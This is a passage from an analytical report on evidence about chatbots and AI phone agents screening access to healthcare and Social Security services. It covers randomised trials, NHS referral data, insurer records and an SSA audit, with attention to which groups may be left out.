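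Participants had little reason to give up. After the researchers assigned people to groups, 81 left the chatbot groups and 20 left the control group. These were about 7.5% and 6.2% of those who began, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also replaced another 98 people because a technical fault stopped the model from replying. In a real service, those 98 would have counted as failures to complete.

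The researchers recorded each participant's education, English fluency, internet habits and experience with language models, and tested whether these affected the comparison. Those tests are in the supplement, and the main results are averages over all participants. The averages show that people can miss much of what a model knows when they talk with it, but not whether people with little schooling or limited English miss more.

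The experiment took place between August and October 2024, and newer models may ask better questions and explain their advice more clearly. Bean and colleagues were unsure whether higher scores on medical tests would mean better results for real users. In their data, neither exam scores nor conversations with simulated patients were good predictors of how well people did.

### Telling a machine less

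People may also describe the same illness differently depending on who they think will read about it. In *Reduced Symptom Reporting Quality During Human-Chatbot Versus Human-Physician Interactions*, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to write simulated reports of unusual headaches and flu-like symptoms. They told some participants that an AI chatbot would read their reports and others that a doctor would. A language model then scored how useful each report was for judging urgency, using a measure that doctors had validated.

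According to the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), reports written for the chatbot were less useful than those for the doctor and shorter, averaging 228.7 characters compared with 255.6. The difference of about 27 characters, or 11%, is roughly the length of "it started suddenly at noon". Length alone would be weak evidence, because people may just leave out courtesies when writing to a machine. The lower usefulness scores are more worrying, but they don't show how many patients would have received the wrong advice.

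The researchers suggest several reasons. People may think that an AI can't understand what is particular about their case, doubt its ability to diagnose, or worry about privacy. The researchers propose showing users an example of a good description and having the chatbot ask for missing details. Telling patients that a nurse will read their answers, where that is true, might also help. This would suit agents that only take messages, but it would need to be tested separately.

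A drop that affects everyone doesn't by itself create a gap between groups. If reports from both groups at the invented clinic became 11% shorter, the ratio of their lengths would stay the same. A gap could still open if triage needs a minimum amount of information. Suppose a safe decision takes four relevant details, and everyone mentions one fewer when writing to a machine. Someone who would have given a doctor seven details still gives enough, but someone who would have given four now gives too few. The drop could also be larger in groups that trust such systems less, and comparing overall averages can't reveal that.

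### Reluctance to start with a bot

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, so the experiments provide little evidence about *s*, the share of people in need who start a conversation. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) studied the decision to start one directly in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*. They first asked 400 people about a recent customer-service contact. More than three-quarters of the chatbot users had waited less than a minute, compared with a quarter to a third of those who dealt with a live agent. But the chatbots had solved 34% to 42% of the problems, and the agents 79% to 87%.

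Their main experiment turned this trade-off into a series of choices. Participants could queue for an agent who would certainly solve the problem, or go straight to a chatbot that might fail and leave them to queue for the agent anyway. Someone who only wants to save time should compare the agent route with:

expected time with the chatbot = chatbot's time + chance of failure × (queue + agent's time)

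If every stage lasts 20 seconds, the agent route takes 40 seconds. The chatbot route also takes 40 seconds on average if the chatbot fails half the time (20 + 0.5 × 40), and 30 seconds if it fails a quarter of the time. Participants made 33 such choices with different figures, then had to sit through three of them in real time before they were paid.

Participants chose the chatbot far less often than the formula recommends. When it would have saved time on average, the share choosing it was between 10 and 70 percentage points too low. Most of this reluctance remained when the researchers removed the words "chatbot" and "live agent" and offered two unnamed waiting routes. The reluctance came partly from uncertainty about how long the process would take and partly from a dislike of being handed over midway. Kagan and colleagues call the combination of these two "gatekeeper aversion".

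Dislike of machines played a smaller role. When the two routes differed only in who seemed to be serving, 49 of 100 people chose the human. Labelling the routes reduced use of the chatbot by up to ten more points, mainly when the waits were longer. The aversion to the machine was slightly stronger in a later experiment, where a real research assistant typed the agent's replies. So people in a real service may be more reluctant to use a chatbot than the basic experiment suggests.

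Showing people the average total time for each route increased use of the chatbot whether waits were short or long. Having the chatbot admit when it couldn't solve a problem, instead of always offering an answer, helped only when waits were short. People were also more willing to try the chatbot when they faced a shorter queue if it failed. The journal version, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, argues that a service that doesn't anticipate people's reluctance to use chatbots can make poor decisions about technology and staffing.

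A clinic should be careful with both the time display and the shorter queue. Suppose the chatbot succeeds for 90% of callers in one group but only 30% in another, because it often misunderstands the second group. With 20-second stages, the average times are 24 and 48 seconds. The clinic could truthfully advertise an overall average of 36 seconds, compared with 40 for an agent, but people in the second group who chose the chatbot on that basis would lose time. Their reluctance to use it would be good judgement rather than a bias to correct. Moving people to the front of the queue after a failed chatbot attempt would help this group, but it would lengthen the wait for anyone who can't use the chatbot at all and rings the staff directly.

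In the experiment, people chose between two queues, with waits of about a minute and no penalty for waiting longer. When a voice agent answers a clinic's only phone number, callers don't have that choice. People who are reluctant to talk to it might ask for a person at once, put off the call or hang up.

Low income doesn't seem to make people especially unwilling to use chatbots. *Chatbot for Social Need Screening and Resource Sharing With Vulnerable Families* (Sezgin, Kocaballi and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 201 adults in American households with incomes below $30,000. About 60% said they would use a chatbot to find help with needs such as food and housing, 30% said maybe, and 10% preferred to talk to a person.

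The survey's differences by age could easily be due to chance, and only 14 respondents were 61 or over, though the researchers describe younger people as keener and the oldest group as preferring human contact. Answers did vary with how much respondents knew about local support programmes. The survey was conducted online, so the share of all low-income families who would prefer a person is probably higher than the 10% it found.

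### A questionnaire that reads itself aloud

The best evidence that a chatbot can suit people who struggle with forms comes from a small study in Seattle and Los Angeles. *HarborBot* (Kocielnik, Agapie and colleagues, 2019) describes a chatbot meant to let emergency departments ask patients about problems such as hunger, debt and unsafe housing without extra staff. Thirty people answered the same 36 questions twice on a tablet, once in an ordinary online survey and once with the chatbot, in random order. The chatbot asked the questions in a chat window, read them aloud and offered simpler wording on request. Users replied mostly by pressing buttons.

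| | Low health literacy (11 people) | High health literacy (19 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the chatbot | 8 | at most 2 |
| Main reasons for their preference | Easier to understand, more personal | The survey was faster and let them set the pace |

At least 17 of the 30 people preferred the survey, so a service that followed the majority's preference would have dropped the version that suited most of the less literate users. Five of the 11 said they had trouble reading or understanding the written survey. One participant with poor eyesight liked hearing the questions. Another, who had frequent panic attacks, said the chat felt like texting her family and made her feel patient.

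The chatbot collected no more information than the survey. People answered 33 questions on average with each, and 87% of their answers matched. The chatbot took nearly nine and a half minutes, more than two and a half minutes longer than the survey, and people rated it as slightly more work. So the chatbot improved comfort and understanding, but not completion. The difference in completion might be larger in a busy waiting room with no researcher nearby.

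It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from conversation. Participants often credited the voice, so a survey that read its questions aloud might have done nearly as well. Some valued the chatbot's sympathetic replies, though others found them fake. One man with low health literacy said he might be more honest when reading a question than when someone seemed to be asking it. HarborBot's buttons and fixed script also avoided most of the misunderstandings that open-ended speech or typing can cause. The results therefore support reading questions aloud and offering simpler wording more than open-ended conversation.

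People with serious needs use such systems. In *Evaluating user experiences with an AI chatbot for health-related social needs* (2026), 98% of 128 users had at least one unmet need, and three-quarters had recently gone short of food. One in ten reported difficulty with reading or comprehension. The study included only people who had used the chatbot, so it can't show whether people with poor literacy were more likely to turn the chatbot down.

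Sezgin and colleagues used their survey to help design DAPHNE, a chatbot that asks families about unmet needs and points them to local help. Ten people from the hospital's network, including a doctor, a nurse, a social-work director and a family advocate, discussed early versions. They wanted more than a list of food banks, because families also need to know whether they qualify and which documents to bring. The revised prototype was available in Somali, Nepali and Spanish, offered a speech option, and included a question about what makes it hard to get food.

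Nine social workers and four community health workers then tried DAPHNE with an invented case. The social workers' ratings gave it a respectable usability score of 72 out of 100. But they warned that families without a device or an internet connection couldn't use it, that it would miss body language, and that it might send people to a food bank that had closed. Some thought speech would help people who read poorly, while others noted that people don't want to discuss hunger aloud in a public place. No families tested the prototype, so the score doesn't show whether a tired parent with limited English would find it easy to use.

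### A chatbot that prepares patients for a doctor

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a large randomised trial at two hospitals in western China, where specialists often see patients without a referral. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients on a phone while they wait. It accepts speech or typing and writes a report for the specialist with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

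The trial's 2,069 participants were patients or their caregivers. Of these, 691 used PreA alone, 689 used it with help from a staff member, and 689 went straight to the specialist. About 15% had primary schooling or less, and 37% had a monthly income below 2,000 yuan.

| | PreA alone | No PreA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation with the specialist | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes | −28.7% |
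| Patients' rating of how easy communication was (out of 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 | +16.0% |
| Doctors' rating of how much the report helped (out of 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 | +113.1% |

The last row exaggerates PreA's advantage, because the report for patients in the comparison group gave only their age and sex. Doctors also spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report, and with that included, the time saving was about 24%. Patients spent three and a half minutes talking to PreA, so their total time in conversation rose from about 4.4 to 6.7 minutes, although they would otherwise have spent those minutes waiting. Patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, which could have influenced their ratings. The doctors' written notes showed no detectable change in how they diagnosed or treated people.

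Doctors in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar doctors outside it, and their patients waited no longer. The researchers didn't assign doctors at random, so part of the difference may reflect which doctors took part. If the gain is real, the extra appointments could offset those that other patients lose when easier access brings more requests from one group.

Consultations became shorter at every level of education and income and in every age group. Patients who used PreA alone did as well as those who had help from staff. Few people dropped out: 21 of 712 with PreA alone and 24 of 713 in each of the other groups. These results are encouraging for people with little schooling, but shorter consultations aren't always better, and the trial didn't follow patients' health afterwards.

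Every patient in the trial also saw a specialist, whatever PreA wrote, so if it misinterpreted an answer, the doctor could ask again a few minutes later. This may explain much of the contrast with the British experiment, where participants had to choose the right service themselves after talking to a chatbot. PreA also led the interview, and its users were describing their own or a relative's illness.

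### Designing with people who read less well

PreA's developers asked 120 patients and carers, 36 community health workers, 38 nurses and 15 doctors from 11 provinces to check early versions of the chatbot for harmful or confusing replies. They then tested it on simulated patients, some of whom behaved like people with low health literacy. The resulting chatbot simplified its language for people who read poorly, accepted help from relatives and aimed to finish in eight to ten exchanges.

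The researchers also tried adapting PreA to local speech and practice by training it further on 515 recorded consultations from Chinese clinics. In tests with simulated patients, this lowered experts' ratings of its diagnoses from 4.67 to 2.47 out of 5, and it failed to offer a needed diagnosis in 30% of cases. It had copied the rushed habits of overworked clinics, including their unfriendly tone. This illustrates the risk of training on past decisions, and it suggests that a clinic should be careful about using its own call recordings to make a chatbot sound local.

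*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related chatbot, P&P Care, for people at home. Older people who helped with the design said they didn't know how to begin or what information to give, and worried that a wrong answer would ruin the consultation. In a pilot with 20 patients in Beijing, 12 preferred speaking to typing. In a rural pilot, only four of ten people in mountainous areas finished, because of poor connections. After the team added offline storage and reduced the data the chatbot needed, completion rose to 98% in a technical test.

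The developers also made video lessons of up to 30 seconds on how to start, manage the time and end the conversation. A trial with 2,113 people, 59% of them rural, in 11 provinces compared the chatbot plus lessons with the chatbot alone. Assessors who didn't know which group each participant was in used the conversations to rate how well participants understood their own health needs. The average score was 2.95 out of 5 with the lessons and 2.34 without.

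People aged 40 or over gained twice as much from the lessons as younger people did (0.76 points compared with 0.38), but the two groups had scored about the same without the lessons, so there was no age gap to close. Rural participants gained less than urban ones (0.53 compared with 0.73), yet Li and colleagues report that rural and urban scores ended up closer together. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so these figures measure the effect of the lessons, not of P&P Care. A clinic could offer similar instruction cheaply, for instance with a recorded message telling callers that they can pause, correct a mistake or ask for a person.

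### Who these experiments leave out

The British experiment probably made the task too easy by giving participants a clear written account of their symptoms. Real patients have to decide what counts as a symptom, remember when it began and find words for it, perhaps in a second language. But the experiment also made some questions too hard, because participants couldn't check details the scenario left out, such as whether the pain gets worse on breathing in. Role-play also removes fear, and fear may make some patients persist and others confused. Reis and colleagues had a partial check on the effects of role-play, because some of their participants actually had the symptoms they were describing. These participants also wrote less useful reports for the chatbot.

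Who takes part is a more serious limitation for a study of access. Bean, Kagan and Sezgin and their colleagues all recruited through Prolific, a website that offers paid research tasks, so their participants could already register for an account, read instructions and finish an online task. Kagan and colleagues also required an approval rating of at least 98% from earlier tasks, then removed people who failed comprehension or consistency checks, which left 597 of the 771 recruits to their main experiment. These exclusions are sensible for measuring how people trade off waiting times, but they remove many of the people who might misunderstand a chatbot.

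Suppose one in ten of a clinic's patients can't use an online chatbot, and 95% of the rest finish the conversation. A study that recruits online would find a completion rate of 95%, while the clinic's true rate would be 85.5%. Matching the sample to the population by age doesn't fix this, because the 75-year-olds on an online panel are the ones who use computers. Bean and colleagues matched their sample to the UK's adult population in this way, and it still contained only English speakers who were comfortable taking part online. Another 392 people left during the opening questionnaire, before they saw a scenario or a chatbot.

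The Chinese hospital trial recruited in waiting rooms, so its participants were more like ordinary patients. They still had to be able to communicate through a mobile phone and complete a questionnaire, and the trial excluded people with psychological disorders or any condition that prevented them from talking with the chatbot. Carers made up 22% of participants, and the researchers approached a carer when an adult patient had no mobile device. A real service should allow this kind of help, but some of the trial's good results for patients with little schooling or poor health may reflect their carers' abilities.

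Researchers mostly could not study disabled people as a group in these experiments. The hospital trial compared results by age, sex, education, work, income and medical specialty, but not by disability. HarborBot's participants included someone with poor eyesight and someone with panic attacks, whose comments were useful but can't be used to estimate how many people like them would finish. A person with slurred speech after a stroke probably would not have met the hospital trial's entry conditions, and might have found an online panel too tiring to join.

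## Records from services that put a chatbot at the entrance

Services that already use chatbots and voice agents have records of real patients and claimants, who lose something if they give up. Many of these people would never join an online research panel. But services rarely assign people to a chatbot at random, and they have no record of anyone who never gets in touch. Much of the published evidence also comes from the companies that make the systems.

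### More referrals for talking therapy

NHS Talking Therapies services treat anxiety and depression in England, and about 70% of the patients referred in 2021 had referred themselves. Limbic, a private company, sells these services a chatbot called Limbic Access. It pops up on the service's website, collects the details needed for a referral and asks standard questions about symptoms, so that a clinician has the answers before the first assessment.

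Habicht and colleagues (2024) compared 14 services that introduced the chatbot with 14 that offered an ordinary online form. They counted referrals in the three months before and the three months after each launch, about 129,400 in all. A review of the study, The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, gives these changes:

| Referrals | Services with the chatbot | Matched services |
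|---|---|---|
| All patients | 30,690 to 36,070 | 30,425 to 32,240 |
| Asian and Asian British | +39% | +8% |
| Black and Black British | +40% | +4% |
| Nonbinary | +179% | −5% |

The published overall increases in referrals are 15% for services with the chatbot and 6% for those without it, but the counts in the table give 17.5% for the chatbot services. The 15% may come from dividing the extra referrals by the later total instead of the earlier one. If referrals to the chatbot services had grown only as fast as referrals to the others, they would have received about 3,500 fewer.

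After allowing for growth in the matched services, referrals rose by about 11% overall, 29% for Asian patients and 35% for Black patients. The gains for Asian and Black patients matter most for unequal access, because these groups have long been less likely to get this treatment. Limbic's *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI* gives an unadjusted rise of 29% for all ethnic-minority patients, so the other minority groups must have gained less.

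The figure for nonbinary patients is the most striking, but it probably represents few people. Only about 2% of the patients who left comments about the chatbot belonged to gender minorities, and a group that small can nearly triple without much effect on a service's total.

Habicht and colleagues chose comparison services with an online form and similar numbers of referrals. They also repeated the analysis with services matched on waiting times, recovery rates and the make-up of their patients. Services launched the chatbot at different times, so a seasonal rise is unlikely to explain the result. Matching can't rule out the effect of other changes a service made at launch, such as a publicity campaign. Assessors working for NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, raised this general problem in NICE's *Supporting documents for consultation* (2025).

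Most of the study's authors had ties to Limbic. NICE's *Committee discussion* says these ties don't invalidate the findings but make independent research important. Outsiders can at least check the referral numbers, which came from data the NHS publishes for every service.

### Why more people referred themselves

Habicht and colleagues looked for reasons in comments that 42,332 patients left after using the chatbot. About 42% said the process was easy, fast or convenient. About 10% said it had made them realise they needed help, and this was more common among Asian and Black patients (15.2%) than white patients (10.0%). About 9% liked not having to deal with a person, and this share was higher among patients from gender minorities (12.4%).

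The absence of a human doesn't fully explain the result. Sin (2024), in *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*, pointed out that the ordinary web form didn't involve a person either. The absence could still matter if the chatbot attracted people who would otherwise have had to phone. Sin also suggested that the chatbot seemed to guide patients through a long list of difficult questions, and that many might have abandoned the form without its encouragement.

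The comments came only from people who had finished a referral, so they can't show why others stopped. They were also short, averaging 51 characters, the length of "It was easier than talking to someone on the phone." Habicht and colleagues sorted them with software trained on a sample they had labelled by hand. This is a reasonable way to count common remarks, but it reveals little about why a particular group had found it hard to ask for help before.

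In a separate randomised experiment, people tried the Limbic chatbot, an ordinary form or an interactive chatbot without AI. The Limbic chatbot got the highest ratings for user experience. This suggests that the AI improved the experience beyond what the friendly layout did, though participants were only imagining that they needed a referral.

Part of the gain may have come from the chatbot being easier to find. It opens by itself when someone visits the website, whereas a patient may have to look for a form. A large button linking to the old form might have produced some of the same increase at little cost, but the study didn't test one.

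### Who the referral figures leave out

Patients didn't have to use the chatbot. Mind Matters, the Surrey service that installed it first, used it to replace a long online form, but patients could still use paper, email or phone, according to NHS England's *Using an AI chatbot to streamline mental health referrals*. The study therefore supports improving an online route while keeping other routes open. It provides much less evidence about services like the Florida neurology practice, where the voice agent answers every call first.

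NICE's committee concluded in 2025 that services could use these chatbots while collecting more evidence, and that people were unlikely to be disadvantaged if services kept several ways to refer. NICE's *Equality impact assessment* describes the chatbot as an additional option rather than a full replacement. A service that later closed its phone line to save money would remove that protection.

The study's headline results do not cover disability, literacy, first language or age. Ethnicity is a poor substitute for language, because many Asian and Black patients in England grew up speaking English. Referrals could rise by 39% among Asian patients overall even if they fell among those who speak little English.

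NICE committee members and their expert advisers worried that a chatbot might misunderstand people with English as an additional language. They also thought that people with low motivation or cognitive difficulties might give up before finishing. Low motivation is a common symptom of depression, so this could affect the patients the service is meant to treat. People living with a violent partner might avoid leaving a written record.

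These were concerns rather than findings, and the evidence against them is weak. Five people with physical or learning disabilities told Limbic that they could use the chatbot. Feedback from users with disabilities and from those aged 60 or over was similar to other users' feedback. But people who had failed to use the chatbot probably left no feedback.

Another Limbic study, *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage and colleagues, 2023), compared 21,568 patients who came through the chatbot with 43,294 who came by other routes. The chatbot patients needed slightly less intensive treatment on average. They were less likely to drop out later, and their first assessments took 41.6 minutes instead of 54.4. Their assessments were still shorter after the researchers adjusted for severity. The difference in severity fits Sin's warning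 that people with worse symptoms, less money or fewer digital skills may not refer themselves online.

A referral is a request for help and doesn't always lead to treatment. Habicht and colleagues found no sign that the chatbot lengthened waits or reduced the number of clinical assessments, but three months may be too short for a backlog to show. About 1.76 million people were referred to NHS Talking Therapies in 2022–23, and NICE's experts estimate that about 670,000 people a year now get an assessment and a course of treatment. If the 3,500 extra referrals led to treatment in the same proportion, about 1,300 more people would have been treated. The study doesn't show what happened to the extra patients afterwards, which was Sin's main question.

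Some of the extra referrals may have come from people whom the service couldn't treat. Mind Matters reported 30% more referrals with the chatbot, but nearly 20% of its referrals turned out to be ineligible, and the chatbot directed those people elsewhere. If a service went from 100 referrals to 130, and 26 of the 130 were ineligible, it would have 104 eligible referrals. That would be a large gain if 25 of the original 100 had been ineligible, but a very small one if nearly all of them had been eligible. Sending people to the right service early can help them, but NICE's committee found a lack of evidence on what happened to them next.

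### How many people finish

Limbic later told NICE that over 90% of people who started a referral finished it. Wysa, a rival chatbot maker, supplied figures for the first part of its referral, which collects personal details. Where the chatbot was the only way to refer online, people completed this part in 117,416 of 128,741 referrals (91.2%). At three services that also offered an ordinary online form, the rates were between 69.1% and 72.5%.

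The lower completion rates don't necessarily mean that more people went without help. When the page also has a form, someone who dislikes the chatbot can switch to the form, leaving an unfinished conversation in the chatbot's records. Without a form, the same person may persist with the chatbot or leave the website. If a service removed its form, the chatbot's completion rate would probably rise, even if fewer people referred themselves.

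A high overall completion rate can also hide a serious problem in a small group. If people with limited English made up 5% of those who started, and only half of them finished compared with 93.4% of everyone else, the overall rate would still be 91.2%. Wysa's totals imply that 11,325 referrals were unfinished but don't show who started them. In July 2025, NICE still listed completion rates as a gap in the evidence.

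Wysa's records also contain signs of wider access. People made more than a third of referrals outside normal working hours and 80% on mobile phones, so many didn't need a computer or a free weekday. The largest group of users was aged 20 to 34, but Wysa said many older people used it too. It also reported more referrals from Asian and Asian British patients than in a matched group who used an online form, which agrees with the Limbic result. All of these figures came from the company rather than from published research.

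### Online forms and booking in general practice

Evidence on GP practices covers far more patients, but it concerns online forms and booking systems rather than chatbots. Like a chatbot, these require patients to go online and describe a problem or choose an appointment. They don't hold a conversation, so this evidence can't show how well people cope with a chatbot's questions.

Ge and Clarke (2024) used 287,194 responses to a 2022 national patient survey to study two online consultation systems, in which patients write to the practice about what they need. They compared practices that received many requests this way with practices that received few. One system asked patients for a short description in their own words, and staff handled all requests through a single process. The other had a longer form that mixed free text with set questions, and practices handled the requests in different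 ways.

With the longer-form system, patients at high-use practices had 20% lower odds of reporting a good overall experience than patients at low-use practices. Their odds of reporting a good experience of making an appointment were 24% lower, and their odds of seeing a preferred GP were 19% lower. They were also more likely to have tried looking after themselves first. With the short-form system, all of these trends were reversed.

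The shorter form may not fully explain the difference, because practices that used it also handled requests differently. Only 170 practices used the shorter form, compared with 2,423 that used the longer one, and practices weren't assigned to a system at random. Still, the difference is a good reason not to treat online access as if it were all the same. It also raises doubts about chatbots that ask as many questions as the symptom checkers described earlier.

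Gaps in patients' experience between social groups were generally smaller at high-use practices. The gap in overall experience between practices with the most and the fewest white patients was 6.4 percentage points smaller with the short form and 2.7 points smaller with the longer one. Average experience was better at high-use practices with the short form, so the smaller gap is good news. It was worse with the longer form, so the gap there may have shrunk partly because the patients who had been happiest became less happy.

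These were differences between practices, not individual patients. A practice with mostly white patients still has some who speak little English, and the comparison can't show how they fared. The survey measured experience, so it doesn't give the share of people in each group who got an appointment.

Results for online booking were less encouraging for older patients and poorer areas. Atherton and Abel (2024) analysed more than 1.3 million responses to the same survey from 2018 and 2019. About 45% of patients knew they could book online, but only 16% had done so. Both figures were lower in poorer areas and fell sharply among people over 75. In interviews, older patients said they preferred the phone, while working patients valued the convenience of booking online.

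Unlike older people, people with long-term conditions were more likely than others to have booked online, with 65% higher odds. Some told interviewers that online booking was useful for routine appointments, which they presumably need more often. So poor health doesn't always make people less able or willing to use a digital route, and people who use a service regularly have more reason to learn how it works.

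People in deprived areas tended to be registered with practices where few patients knew about or used online booking. Practices also differed in how many appointments they put online and how patients had to register. Part of the social gap may therefore come from the practices rather than from patients' abilities, and practices could reduce that part without teaching patients computer skills. The survey predates the pandemic, which pushed many more people online, so its rates are out of date even if the differences between groups remain.

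### A count of every stage at a French insurer

Services rarely publish how many people they lose at each stage. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports these numbers for Mo, a chatbot at the health insurer Alan. Alan's members could already message a doctor through its app. For three weeks in autumn 2024, the company offered Mo to a random half of the patients whose questions the chatbot could handle.

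| Stage | Patients | Share of those offered Mo |
|---|---|---|
| Offered Mo | 474 | 100% |
| Didn't reply within 15 minutes | 53 | 11% |
| Declined | 81 | 17% |
| Accepted | 340 | 72% |
| Finished the conversation | 298 | 63% |

Alan's published success rates are higher than the last column suggests. The company reports an acceptance rate of 81%, which leaves out the 53 people who didn't reply, and a completion rate of 88%, which covers only those who accepted. The supervising doctors rated 95% of finished conversations as good or excellent. All three figures are correct, but of everyone offered Mo, about 60% finished a conversation that the doctors rated good or excellent.

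Of the 176 people who didn't finish with Mo, 134 never began, so a team that studied only the conversations would miss three-quarters of the loss. In the served-share formula, most of this loss counts under the share who start. Some of these people probably didn't object to chatbots. Lizée and colleagues thought that many who didn't reply expected an answer later and had stopped watching the chat.

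Nobody lost access to care by refusing Mo, because a doctor took over. Of the 1,566 conversations started in those weeks, 640 went straight to people, mostly because they concerned insurance or showed signs of mental distress. If Mo had been the only option, more than a third of the patients offered it might have gone without an answer, though some would surely have accepted it if they couldn't have a doctor.

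Doctors also checked each of Mo's 1,265 messages within 15 minutes and spoke to the patient at the end. They hid three messages and found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one conversation. Patients offered Mo rated their conversations slightly higher than patients who weren't (4.58 compared with 4.42 out of 5). But only 17% of the first group and 24% of the second gave a rating, and many were rating a chatbot and a doctor together.

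For each stage, the records give only the patients' age and gender. Patients who declined were on average slightly younger than those who accepted (31.0 years compared with 32.5), so there was no sign that older people were more reluctant. But half of the patients offered Mo were between 27 and 36, and the oldest was 64. They were also already using an insurer's app to message a doctor, so the results can't be used to predict how many 80-year-olds would accept such a chatbot from their own clinic. Alan deserves credit for publishing the whole count, though five of the study's six authors worked there.

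### The US Social Security phone line

The largest set of records comes from the US Social Security Administration's national phone line, which many older and disabled people call. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) audits that line for the year to September 2025. A senator requested the audit because of concerns about waiting times.

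The agency moved the line to a new phone system in August 2024. One of its features is a conversational chatbot that answers 74 common questions. Other automated services confirm what benefits someone receives, replace Medicare cards, report on claims and send out forms. Callers can use them at any hour and can ask for a member of staff on weekdays. The 93.5 million calls that year ended in these ways:

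| What happened to the call | Calls | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|
| Automation handled it | 34.7 million | 37% |
| Staff handled it | about 33 million | 35% |
| It was abandoned | about 23 million | 25% |
| The caller got a busy message | about 3 million | 3% |

The agency adds the first two rows together and says it served 68 million callers, 65% more than in the previous year. Automation handled 51% of these, or almost 2.9 million calls a month, up from about 300,000 a month a year earlier. These figures are counts of calls, so someone who called four times may be counted four times.

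The increase seems to have come entirely from automation. If 68 million is 65% more than the previous year's total, that total was about 41 million. Automation would have handled about 3.6 million of those calls, leaving more than 37 million for staff, compared with about 33 million in the year of the audit. These estimates are rough because the auditors didn't check the earlier year's figures and the agency was using a different phone system then. The later automation figure may also be too high because, until April 2025, the agency counted a caller who chose two automated options as two calls.

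### What it means to be served by automation

The agency reports containment, meaning that automation handles a call without staff, as a success and counts every such call as served. Containment helps a caller who wants a form at ten at night, and it leaves staff free for someone else. But it doesn't show whether callers got what they needed. The agency counts a man who asks how to replace his Social Security card and gets the right answer, and it seems to count a woman who asks why her payment has stopped, hears some general information and gives up.

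The audit also cites a survey open only to callers who had spoken to staff. Of those who answered, 87% said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. Callers who dealt only with automation could comment through the agency's website, which collects feedback on all its services together.

The 87% therefore applies to at most half of the callers counted as served. If it holds for everyone who spoke to staff, about 29 million of their calls were resolved. The share resolved among all 68 million would then be between 42%, if automation resolved none of its calls, and 94%, if it resolved all of them. The published figures can't narrow this range.

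The agency had five commissioners or acting commissioners during the year, and the measures it published also changed. In June 2025 its website showed waits for callbacks, the share of calls answered and how often callers got a busy message. In July it removed these and kept the number and percentage of calls handled by automation, the total served and the average time to answer. Readers that month could see how many calls automation had handled but not how many callers had failed to get through.

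### Calls that ended without service

About 25 million calls ended without the caller being served, but most of these weren't failures of the chatbot. In 21.3 million, the caller was waiting for staff. Some callers hung up while on hold, and others missed all three of the agency's attempts to call them back. The agency also cancelled any callbacks it hadn't made by the end of the day, and those callers had to start again. Most of the remaining calls ended with a message telling the caller to try later because every queue was full.

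The closest measure of people giving up on automation covers only May to September 2025, when 3.8 million callers hung up in the automated system without answering a prompt or completing a task. That is about one for every seven calls the agency counted as served in those months. Some may have dialled the wrong number or changed their minds, and others may have been unable to make themselves understood, but the records don't separate these groups.

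The agency has good evidence that the phone line improved. The old system could hold about 12,000 calls before callers got a busy message, while some queues on the new one could hold up to 40,000. The average time to answer fell from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 minutes in September, and the auditors confirmed that the agency had calculated this measure correctly.

That average makes the wait look shorter than it was, because the agency counts anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. Most callers who reached staff did so through a callback. The other measures also improved, though:

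| Average wait | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published time to answer | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Callers who stayed on hold until staff answered | 1 hour 40 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Callers who waited for a callback | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes |

Callbacks probably help people who can't spend an hour on hold, or who find it painful to hold a phone that long. They may be harder for people who are slow to reach the phone, don't hear it ring or share it with others. Callers also weren't told when to expect the callback, so they couldn't easily arrange for a relative to be there to help.

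The chatbot accounts for only part of the drop in waiting times. The number of staff available to answer the national line fell by 13% between October 2024 and June 2025. In July the agency began moving about 1,000 field-office employees a day onto the line, and the average time to answer fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 in one month. Automation may have kept the queue shorter than it would otherwise have been, but the sudden drop came after the agency added staff to answer calls.

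Those employees couldn't serve visitors at their offices on the same days. After the earlier closings, crowding at field offices deterred many applicants. The agency said it was monitoring office waits and had found no major problems, but the auditors didn't check this claim. If office waits did grow, some of the improvement in phone service meant longer waits for people who had gone to an office because they couldn't manage the phone.

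The audit doesn't break down callers by age, disability, language or schooling, so the agency's totals don't show which groups automation helped. Callers who got a quick automated answer may mostly have had simple questions and spoken clearly, while those who needed staff still faced a long wait. Or automation may have helped many older and disabled callers who used to give up on hold.

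## Complaints about AI phone receptionists and the legal duties they raise

The US Social Security Administration can count the callers who hung up on its automated system, but its records don't show why. Complaints often give the reason. Some of the most detailed concern Emma, a voice agent that answers the phone at GP surgeries in England. Emma is made by the start-up QuantumLoopAI and takes calls for about a million patients, according to NDTV. Many of the complaints went to local branches of Healthwatch, an organisation that collects patients' views on health and social care.

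### What Emma does

The fullest account is Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), which draws on six months of conversations with patients, surgeries and suppliers across South Yorkshire. Emma, the AI receptionist, answers at once, however many people are ringing. It asks why the patient is calling, takes details such as name, date of birth and address, and sends the surgery a written request. Staff read the request and decide what happens next, and a GP makes any clinical decision. Patients told Healthwatch Doncaster that nobody had explained this process to them.

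So Emma mostly takes messages, though it may sometimes do more. One patient who described her symptoms on a call was told to go to A&E, which is advice about urgency. *QUANTUMLOOP TECHNOLOGIES LTD*, the company's Digital Marketplace listing for public-sector buyers, advertises automated triage as "coming soon". With automated triage, there might be no staff to catch a mistake before the patient acted on it.

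### How one phone line unravelled

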